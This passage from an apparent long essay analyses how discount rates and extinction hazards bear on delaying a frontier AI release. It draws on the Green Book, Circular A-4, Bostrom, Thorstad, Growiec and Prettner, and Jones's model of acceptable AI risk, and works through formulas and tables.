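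Disaster risk lowers part of the rate in this calculation, whereas it only raised the rate in the old formula. Both treatments can be right, because a disaster may wipe out a project's benefits, which justifies a higher rate, or leave people poor enough to need them more, which justifies a lower one. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects such as pandemic preparedness, whose benefits are greatest when society is in trouble. They would also leave the risk of individual death out of the rate, so that it reflects society's prospects rather than those of its present members.

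Their evidence for falling rates is weaker than the simple example with 1% and 7% might suggest. Growth in British consumption since 1830 has not varied enough, or stayed high or low for long enough, to justify much of a fall. The case rests on the possibility that growth slows permanently, which many of the people they surveyed expect. They recommend 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Beyond that, they would drop standard rates and analyse welfare directly, because tiny errors in the rate make such a large difference.

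### Circular A-4

In 2003, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Agencies report results at two discount rates, 7% and 3%. The 7% rate reflects the return on private investment before tax. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and is estimated from the return on long-term government debt.

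Neither the 3% rate nor the 7% rate falls with time. For regulations with important effects on later generations, the 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a lower but positive rate, and gives Weitzman's averaging argument as one reason. A payment of $100 due in a century is worth $5.20 today at 3% and 12 cents at 7%. An official who thought the two rates equally likely to be right should average these values, which gives $2.66, rather than use the average rate of 5%, which gives 76 cents.

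The Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single default of 2% in November 2023. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) reports that the draft had proposed 1.7%, and that the new version applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to most final ones from January 2025.

In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the order revokes the 2023 circular and reinstates the 2003 one. The rates for American regulations in December 2026 are therefore 3% and 7% again. The government also publishes separate rates each year for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that these do not apply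 to regulatory analysis.

### What the rules imply for an AI delay

Neither the British nor the American rules bind private developers, but they would matter if a government were appraising a regulation that made developers wait. The table shows how much value a benefit due today loses if it is delayed, and how much 100 units of benefit due in a century are worth now.

| Rule | Starting rate | Lost in a three-month delay | Lost in a one-year delay | 100 due in a century |
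| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green Book, February 2026 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 5.08 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommended schedule | 3% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 7.78 |
| Circular A-4, lower rate | 3% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 5.20 |
| Circular A-4, higher rate | 7% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.12 |
| Circular A-4 of 2023, revoked | 2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 13.80 |

The British rates do not start to fall until year 31, so the fall affects the value of the long future that a catastrophe would destroy, but not the near-term losses from a short delay.

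The hurdle for delay shows how much. Let V be the present value of one unit of welfare a year for as long as welfare counts, and assume the background hazard is the same before and after release. Waiting a year gives up one year of life at the improved level, if the release would have succeeded, and gives back one year of ordinary life. The schedule affects neither. Waiting is worthwhile if

fall in P > [(1 − P) − 1/q] / V

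In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe (P) is 5% and welfare rises tenfold (q). If welfare is discounted at a constant 4%, V is 25 and the hurdle is 3.4 percentage points. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, V is 57, the average of 100 and about 14, and the hurdle drops to 1.5 points. Delaying a benefit from this year to next reduces its value by about 3.9% in both cases. A safety programme that cut the risk from 5% to 3% in a year would justify waiting only in the second case.

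The Green Book's own schedule has a smaller effect because its rates fall less. The closest it has to rates for welfare are the February health rates, which start at 1.5% and fall to 1.286% and then 1.071%. The hurdle is 1.3 points if the rate stays at 1.5% forever, and 1.1 if it falls as scheduled and the last rate continues indefinitely. But the table stops at year 125, and an analyst who ignored later years would get 1.4. Leaving out those years therefore changes the hurdle more than letting the rates fall does.

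Applying the American rates directly to welfare would again use a consumption rate for something that is not consumption. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 2.6 percentage points at the 3% rate and 6 points at the 7% rate. The second figure is more than the entire 5% risk, so even a year of work that made the model perfectly safe would not be worth the wait.

Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis instead of a standard schedule for "transformational" projects, including ones that may change the economy's growth rate. A frontier AI release could well be such a project.

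### Falling rates and broken plans

Ramsey argued for a constant rate because generations using falling rates would disagree even if nobody had learnt anything new. Weitzman's falling rates avoid this problem because people learn over time.

Suppose the unknown rate is a hazard, such as the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a project's benefits. Its possible values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4%, so low hazards are more likely than high ones. Brody and Hughston show that the average discount factor is then 1/(1 + 0.04t), which economists call hyperbolic discounting. The yearly discount rate starts at 4% and falls to 2% by year 25. People who reach year 25 without a catastrophe have good evidence that the hazard is low, and Bayes' rule lowers their average estimate to exactly 2%. They will therefore still want to follow their original plan.

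Present bias can produce the same curve for a different reason. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to whatever is happening now, so the steep part of the curve moves forward with them as time passes. They may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, then take the £100 when day 30 arrives, even though they have learnt nothing new.

Government schedules can cause similar reversals, because each new appraisal starts from year 0. On the February schedule, £103.2 million in year 41 is worth more than £100 million in year 40, because the rate between those years is 3.0%. In 39 years' time, the same choice would fall under the 3.5% band, and the earlier payment would be worth more. This reversal is reasonable only if people are by then as uncertain about the distant future as they are now, and have learnt that the higher rate is right for the near future.

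Bostrom remarks that present bias could postpone the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) indefinitely. Suppose a launch immediately lowers welfare by 6 units, mainly through danger and upheaval, and brings benefits totalling 10 units from the following year onwards. Each year of waiting lowers welfare by 1 unit, and that loss also comes the following year. Someone without present bias would launch at once, for a net gain of 4, because waiting a year reduces the gain to 3.

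Now suppose the decision maker gives everything after the current year only 70% of its normal weight. Launching now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6, or 1, while launching next year is worth 0.7 × (10 − 6 − 1), or 2.1. So they wait, intending to launch next year. A year later the numbers are the same, so they wait again.

This happens only if the costs of launching come early and the benefits come late, as they might if the main benefit were extra decades at the end of people's lives. The decision maker must also be free to reconsider each year, and must be either unaware of the bias or unable to commit to a launch date. Even then, waiting may be right if the danger is still falling quickly.

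A company deciding when to release a model is often in the opposite position. Revenue and prestige arrive within weeks, while much of the possible harm comes later and falls on other people. Present bias then favours releasing too early. A developer might sincerely plan six months of safety testing while the model is in training, then cut the testing to two months once the model is ready to sell.

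## Bostrom's ten million years and extinction hazard as a discount rate

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years in settling space. Existential risk covers human extinction and anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The ten-million-year figure depends on an extremely low background hazard. With the extinction risks that experts and forecasters usually give, a one-point reduction justifies a delay of between four and eighty years. If Bostrom's figure applied to AI, a developer who could make a model slightly safer by waiting should wait for as long as it took.

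### Where the ten million years come from

Bostrom's opening argument seems to favour haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, a civilisation that settled all of them would have a population of 10^23, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future would last one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that, or ten million years, so it would justify any shorter delay. Bostrom says "over" ten million because the stars should last longer than a billion years.

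This reasoning requires a pure time preference (ρ) of zero. Even a ρ of 0.001% a year would shrink the value of a benefit ten million years away by a factor of e^100. The reasoning also depends on the impersonal view, since almost none of the people who would benefit exist yet. Bostrom reaches quite different results in the 2026 paper that counts only existing people. Finally, the reasoning assumes that humanity will survive the wait.

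To drop this last assumption, bring in the background hazard h₀. After T years, time preference and the chance of extinction have together shrunk the expected value of the prize by a factor of e^((ρ + h₀)T). If waiting lowers the catastrophe probability P by one percentage point, it breaks even when

(1 − P + 0.01) × e^(−(ρ + h₀)T) = 1 − P

For small P, this gives a delay of about

T = 0.01 / (ρ + h₀)

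| Yearly hazard while waiting | ρ | Basis | Delay worth one percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | 0 | A future of about a billion years | 10 million years |
| One in 14,000 | 0 | The highest natural hazard that fits human history | 140 years |
| 0.1% | 0 | Stern's allowance for extinction | 10 years |
| 0.18% | 0 | Ord's one in six per century | 5.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | Stern's hazard with Nordhaus's time preference | 7.5 months |

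The formula does not depend on how many people the future could hold. A future with 10^23 people rather than 10^11 makes a catastrophe worse, but it makes each year of delay worse by the same proportion. Astronomical populations can therefore justify spending almost any amount of money on safety, but not an almost unlimited delay.

The formula leaves out the value of ordinary life during the wait. That is reasonable if the population afterwards will be ten trillion times larger, but not if the release brings a modest improvement. If welfare only doubles and the hazard stays the same, a percentage point of risk reduction justifies about twice the delay in the table. It also justifies twice the delay if the release has only a 50% chance of success, because half the time there is no benefit to postpone.

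### Natural hazards

Human beings have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the natural hazard of extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this fact to estimate an upper limit on the hazard in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the hazard were a constant one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they are almost certain that the natural hazard is lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, and they treat this as a more tentative limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the tentative limit to one in 870,000.

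At that last rate, a percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of 8,700 years. A wait of ten million years would still be far too long, because humanity would have only about one chance in 100,000 of surviving it.

Humanity's long record of survival might be luck, since only survivors can look back at their own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the hazard were high, most species that survived to develop science would have done so quickly, and so would have a short past. In their simplest model, correcting for this survivorship bias raises the limits on the hazard by less than a factor of two. The method fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

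The fossil record also fits their limits. By the highest estimate they cite, a typical mammal species faces an extinction hazard of about one in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years.

None of this evidence covers dangers people have created, including AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the hazard that year was more than four times their most cautious limit. Natural threats may also have become more dangerous. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the limit does not account for how such threats might interact with the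 fragility of modern civilisation.

### Human-made hazards

Human-made dangers have no comparable track record, so estimates of their risk are judgements. The best known is Toby Ord's one in six. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that Ord drew on estimates for separate risks and wanted the total to be the right order of magnitude. They add that his estimate involves some guesswork, and that critics consider its figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophes produced a similar estimate, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100.

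In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk with 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that after several months of exchanging arguments, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6%, while the superforecasters' was 1%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer one estimate to the other, and accuracy on three-year questions may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100.

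The table converts these totals into constant yearly hazards.

| Estimate | Includes AI? | Yearly hazard | Delay worth one percentage point (ρ = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 survey | Yes | 0.23% | 4.4 years |
| Ord | Yes | 0.18% | 5.5 years |
| Ord, with AI removed | No | 0.077% | 13 years |
| Tournament experts | Yes | 0.079% | 13 years |
| Tournament superforecasters | Yes | 0.013% | 78 years |

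Ord's figure shows how much double-counting AI matters. He puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten. If the other dangers are independent of it, they amount to 7.4% over the century, and excluding AI from the total more than doubles the delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would justify.

How much AI risk to remove from the discount rate depends on who is deciding. A government that could pause every developer should remove all the AI risk that the pause would hold back. A single company should remove only the risk from its own model, because rivals' models may still cause a catastrophe while it waits.

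Other surveys focus on AI, so they can inform P but not the background hazard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports lower numbers from a newer expert panel, whose forecast for a catastrophe involving AI was 0.3% by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking the panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, both from AI and from any source. Even the any-source question would not give a background extinction hazard, because such a catastrophe may leave the rest of humanity alive.

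Someone who cannot choose between estimates has to average them, and the right way to average depends on what the release would do. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's 0.1% is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. If the unknown hazard will continue after the release, the low-hazard case has a longer expected future and dominates the average, just as low discount rates did in Weitzman's argument. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth a delay of 55 years. If a successful release would replace the unknown hazard with a known one, the value of success is the same in both cases. The relevant hazard is then the plain average of 0.055%, and the same reduction in risk is worth a delay of 18 years.

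### Thorstad on persistent risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that if humanity remains in great danger, work on reducing the danger can be less valuable, because the future it might save is probably short. People who think humanity is in great danger usually consider this a reason to work hard on reducing the danger.

Thorstad's simplest model measures time in centuries. Each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

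v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of present life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of extinction this century falls by fr. Surviving the century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. The risk cancels out because a higher risk makes the project more likely to prevent extinction but also shortens the expected future it would save. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are therefore both worth half a century's value.

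If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, a higher estimate of the background risk makes it less valuable. One point is worth 0.01v/r, which is five years of life at a risk of 20% a century and five hundred years at 0.2%. The same arithmetic limited Bostrom's delay, but here the benefit is measured in years of present life instead of years of waiting.

Thorstad also considers a future that keeps getting better. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century, but fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the results are 4.5 centuries and 49,950. Faster growth makes a high estimate of risk reduce the value of the cut more, because most of the future's value then lies in centuries that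 people are unlikely to reach. If the growth begins with the release, it doesn't change how long a developer should wait for a percentage point of safety, because delay postpones the whole sequence of centuries.

Even a permanent reduction only partly solves the problem. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a 20% risk, a permanent cut of 10% is worth five ninths of a century, and one of 90% is worth 45 centuries. The second benefit is large, but far smaller than the billions of years in Bostrom's calculation.

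All of these results assume no pure time preference. If ρ is 1%, a higher hazard reduces the future's value by a smaller share than it would without time preference, so cutting this year's hazard by a tenth is worth 5.5 times as much at a hazard of 1% a year as at 0.1%. Thorstad is mainly arguing with people who reject time preference, so the assumption is fair against them. But a government that discounts welfare at 1% cannot use the model to conclude that a higher hazard never strengthens the case for reducing it temporarily.

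### The time of perils

Many people who consider extinction likely this century do not expect the danger to last. On the "time of perils" view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, technology has given people the power to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. Those who hold this view expect the risk to become very low if people survive the next few centuries.

Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20% forever. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value drops to a tenth of a century in both cases. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to concentrate on surviving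 if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

So the danger has to end soon and fall a very long way. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how that would cut the risk so steeply. International unity, for example, would lead decision makers to consider the whole world instead of one country. By Thorstad's reckoning, that would make extinction at most twenty times as important to a large country, and the figure is under seven for India or China, which each have over 15% of the world's population. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Mars would be a poor refuge from a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth.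 (Thorstad takes more seriously the argument that richer societies will buy more safety, which later models of growth and risk develop.)

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for instance by giving one actor the ability to manage every other risk. That possibility is central to the reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as a society lives with the technology. Superintelligence poses a transition risk because it might kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive, they may not face that danger again. A constant hazard rate treats this one-time risk as though it recurred every year, and if superintelligence is impossible, the danger never arises.

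The essay gives a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's survival for the very long term. Its author admits this is a subjective guess, but even a small chance greatly increases the expected length of the future. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hazard soon falls to one in a million a year, and a 95% chance that it stays at Thorstad's 20% a century. The expected length of the future is then about 50,000 years, compared with 450 if the hazard were certain to stay at 20% a century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero.

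This is a good reply to the claim that reducing risk has only modest value. Whether it also justifies a long delay depends on what ends the dangerous period. Suppose the hazard is 20% a century now and will be 0.1% a century once the danger has passed. If a successful AI release ends the danger, waiting prolongs it, and one percentage point of added safety justifies about four and a half years of delay. If the danger will end in two centuries with or without the release, waiting does not prolong it, and the same point justifies more than 900 years. People who expect AI to rescue humanity from its other risks therefore have a reason to hurry that does not apply to people who expect better institutions to do so.

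### Births, deaths and impatience

Growiec and Prettner start from individual impatience instead of the value of the future. In their model, a person survives each year with probability (1 − m)(1 − h). Without pure time preference, expected lifetime utility is the sum over all years t of

(1 − m)^t × (1 − h)^t × u(c_t)

where u(c_t) is the utility of that year's consumption. The two hazards play identical roles, since a selfish person has no reason to care whether everyone else dies too. With m at 2.5% and h at 0.1%, the discount rate is about 2.6%.

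A family line also has births. If the yearly birth rate is b, the family's size changes by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year until extinction, and its expected utility is the sum of

(1 − h)^t × [(1 + b)(1 − m)]^t × u(c_t)

The discount rate is now roughly m + h − b. When births exactly replace deaths, the rate is just h, or 0.1% in the example. If the family grows by 0.5% a year, the rate is −0.4%, so later years count for more than earlier ones, and the sum is infinite if consumption is constant. A family that cares about the average welfare of its members rather than the total ignores growth and discounts at h.

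Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene", for which a birth only partly makes up for a death because a child inherits only half of each parent's genes. Individual mortality therefore still has part of its effect. If each birth makes up for half a death, the rate in the example is about 1.4%.

Their last case is a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. If the planner knew the date of extinction, only m would affect how each person weighed the years before it, because a known end date does not make any earlier year less certain. If the date is uncertain, h matters too, and the planner's long-run rate is m + h − b, the same as the family's. Their formula gives a different, changing rate in the early years because it adds the whole population as newcomers every year. If it added only actual births, the planner's rate for a stable population would be h from the start.

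### A hazard that policy can lower

These results lead to Growiec and Prettner's paradox of doom, in which fear of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent it. This neglect makes extinction more likely, which makes people even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception: if people believe that a particular measure will lower the hazard, they can adopt it and revise their estimate of the hazard back down.

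This exception covers nearly every measure that the paradox is supposed to discourage, because lowering the hazard is the whole purpose of preventing extinction. Someone deciding whether to adopt such a measure should compare a future at the present hazard h with a future at the lower hazard h′. If welfare is constant at 1 a year, a permanent reduction is worth

1/(ρ + h′) − 1/(ρ + h)

Using the old hazard to discount the benefits of removing it would amount to assuming that the measure had failed.

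The table gives the value of four measures in years of present welfare. They respond very differently to a tenfold increase in the hazard.

| Measure | ρ = 0, h = 0.1% | ρ = 0, h = 1% | ρ = 1%, h = 0.1% | ρ = 1%, h = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one percentage point off a single risk, once | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cut this year's hazard by a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Cut the hazard by a tenth permanently | 111 | 11 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
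| Bring the hazard down to 0.05% permanently | 1,000 | 1,900 | 4.3 | 45 |

The paradox holds in the top row, where the measure removes one danger and leaves the others in place. It also holds for permanently cutting the hazard by a tenth, if there is no time preference. But with or without time preference, reducing the hazard to a fixed low level is worth more when the danger is greater. For example, a society that knew how to reduce its yearly hazard to 0.05% would have a stronger reason to do so if it learned that the current hazard was 1% rather than 0.1%.

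Most real measures address only one of several dangers, so they are worth more in combination. Suppose pandemics and nuclear war each carry a hazard of 0.5% a year, and a programme for each could cut its hazard to 0.05%. With no time preference, the expected length of the future is 100 years. Either programme alone raises it to 182 years, and both together to 1,000. A pessimist who assesses the programmes separately may reject both, even though the pair is an excellent investment.

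The paradox is also too weak to explain much of the present neglect of extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of around 5% a year, and that experiments find an average of 33% for individuals. Adding Ord's 0.18% to a rate of 5% lowers the value of a permanent stream of benefits by only 3.5%. Growiec and Prettner also say that governments mostly behave as though the hazard were close to zero, so their neglect of it cannot come from impatience caused by the hazard.

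Treating extinction risk as a discount rate is correct when nobody can change the hazard. If a large asteroid might arrive at any time and no one could deflect it, we would have good reason to spend less on benefits for the distant future, including a safer AI release decades from now. But a government that pauses AI development can also work on other dangers during the pause. If it halves the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the longest delay justified by a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk doubles from ten years to twenty.

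## Jones's model of AI growth against extinction risk

The calculations so far used an assumed value for a successful release. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives that value from economic growth and longer lives, then asks how large a risk of extinction those gains could justify. His answers range from under 1% to over 99%, depending mostly on the curvature of utility (η) and on whether AI also prevents ordinary deaths. Time preference matters too, but in one important case discounting the future less makes a planner accept far more risk.

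Jones, a Stanford economist, published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. According to Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), he cautions that none of the results are predictions or prescriptions.

### When to switch AI off

In the simple model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year. While it runs, the AI carries a yearly extinction hazard, δ. Jones makes everything happen at once: consumption per person jumps from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c forever. If there are N people and each gets welfare u(c) a year, expected welfare is

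e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

Running the AI slightly longer reduces the chance of survival at the proportional rate δ. It also raises the survivors' welfare, at the proportional rate g × c × u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility. Society should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

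Neither ρ nor N appears in the rule. Someone who discounts at 5% values a constant future one-fifth as much as someone who discounts at 1%, but the higher rate reduces the gain from growth and the loss from extinction by the same factor.

The AI is worth starting only if g/δ, the ratio of the growth rate to the hazard rate, is above 6. The ratio is 10 at a hazard of 1% and 5 at a hazard of 2%, so at 2% society should never turn the AI on. The cutoff is a hazard of about 1.67%, whatever the value of η. η determines how long to keep the AI running, because people value their lives more as they get richer, and a high η makes that value rise faster.

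With logarithmic utility, v rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of e, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The table gives the best running time and the total extinction risk. Its middle row applies the rule to a hazard between the two that Jones uses.

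| Yearly hazard | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% risk | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 2% | Never start | Never start | Never start |

Jones says the hazards are made up. With log utility, raising the hazard from 1% to 2% changes the optimal choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. Nobody can yet measure such a hazard to within a factor of two.

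Rich and poor people should also disagree. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start the AI at any hazard below 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse any hazard above 0.8%.

### How ordinary growth brings ρ back

Time preference cancels out of the simple model because all growth stops when the AI does. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, spreads the risk over the years the AI runs and lets consumption grow by 2% a year without the AI. When η is 1.01, which makes utility nearly logarithmic, and the hazard is 1%, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15.

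The reason is easiest to see with exactly logarithmic utility. Let g₀ be the growth rate without AI. The AI then adds only g − g₀ to growth, and people who switch it off still have ordinary growth to look forward to. The stopping rule becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

With 10% growth under AI, 2% without it and a 1% hazard, the right-hand side is 8. Society should then run the AI for 16 years if ρ is 5%, for 10 years if ρ is 2%, and not at all if ρ is 1% or less. A lower ρ shortens the run because more patient people put more value on the slow growth they would get without AI, which extinction would take away.

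### How much one-time risk to accept

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk. The choice is to release the AI or never release it. Releasing it kills everyone immediately with probability P. If it doesn't, consumption grows faster forever, and mortality may fall too.

The model adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year. If b is the yearly birth rate and m the individual mortality hazard, the effective discount rate on welfare per person is

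ρ − b + m

This is the long-run rate of Growiec and Prettner's planner, with time preference added and the background extinction hazard left out.

Let U₀ be total welfare without AI and U₁ total welfare after a successful release. Release is worthwhile if (1 − P)U₁ is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

P* = 1 − U₀/U₁

For η = 2, a person's yearly welfare is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. With an effective discount rate of D and consumption growth of g, total welfare per person now alive is 7/D − 1/(D + g). Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so D is 2%. Ordinary growth of 2% gives 350 − 25, or 325. Growth of 10% gives 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

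If the AI also halves mortality to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. D then falls to 1.5%, total welfare with AI rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

The table gives Jones's results. The last two columns are for a singularity, meaning an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
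| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When η is 1 or less, the acceptable extinction risk for a singularity is 100%, so any chance of survival would justify the gamble. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a higher η. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With η = 2, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would add only a sixth.

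If only consumption improves, the welfare ratio q cannot exceed 7/6 at η = 2. Replacing the tenfold improvement with 7/6 in the earlier example of a year's delay lowers the hurdle from 0.94 percentage points to about 0.15, so people who are already comfortable have much less reason to hurry towards higher consumption than towards a cure for ageing.

The upper limit on utility may rise with technology. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that new medicines, foods and electronics may let a rich person today live better than anyone could have a thousand years ago, however wealthy. If a singularity doubled the limit from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk would be 54% instead of 7.1%, with η = 2 and no change in mortality. Jones's caution about growth therefore depends on AI providing more of roughly the same goods we already have.

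The result also depends on how fast consumption would grow without AI. If it didn't grow at all, the acceptable risk for 10% growth at η = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 12%.

The limit does not apply to longer lives, because they add years rather than consumption. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since for an individual both are chances of dying. The same assumption makes a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

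### When lower discounting favours the gamble

In Jones's model, someone who cares more about the future accepts less extinction risk only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. The table shows the acceptable risk for a singularity when η is 2.

| ρ − b | Mortality after release | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate with AI | Acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 7.1% |
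| −0.45% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 30% |
| −0.45% | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 91% |

In the first two rows, people risk a long future to get rich immediately. A lower discount rate makes that future more valuable with or without the singularity, but the increase is slightly larger without it, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk does too.

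In the last two rows, halving mortality lowers the effective rate by half a percentage point. With constant welfare, the value of the future is inversely proportional to that rate. Going from 2% to 1.5% makes the future a third more valuable, whereas going from 0.55% to 0.05% makes it eleven times more valuable. An elevenfold gain justifies any extinction risk below 10/11, or about 91%. The extra consumption barely changes this limit, which is also 91% at η = 3.

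The half point comes from an assumption about births, so the figure looks less like a finding about patience. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so someone who lives twice as long has twice as many children, and population grows half a point faster forever. After a thousand years, the population would be about 150 times what it would have been at the old mortality rate.

Jones anticipates the worry and answers it with a different example. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years LE, and nobody discounts. Welfare per year in the long run is then

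(1 − P) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling life expectancy doubles this, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. The acceptable risk is this high even though population does not grow forever in this example.

But 50% is far below 91%, and population still doubles. Assuming that population was stable before the release (b = m = 1%) shows how much depends on births in the same singularity, with mortality halved and η = 2. Jones's two discounting cases then correspond to ρ = 2% and ρ = 0.55%.

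| Assumption | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% | ρ close to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth rate per person stays the same (Jones) | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Number of births a year stays the same | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| Births fall so that population stays the same | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Only people alive at the release count | 24% | 36% | 52% |

Jones is right that the reversal doesn't require endless population growth. If the number of births stays the same, lower discounting still raises the acceptable risk, but by much less. The population does have to get larger, though. If births fall to keep it constant, longer lives don't add to the total amount of life, so the planner gains nothing from lower mortality and lower discounting is again a reason for caution.

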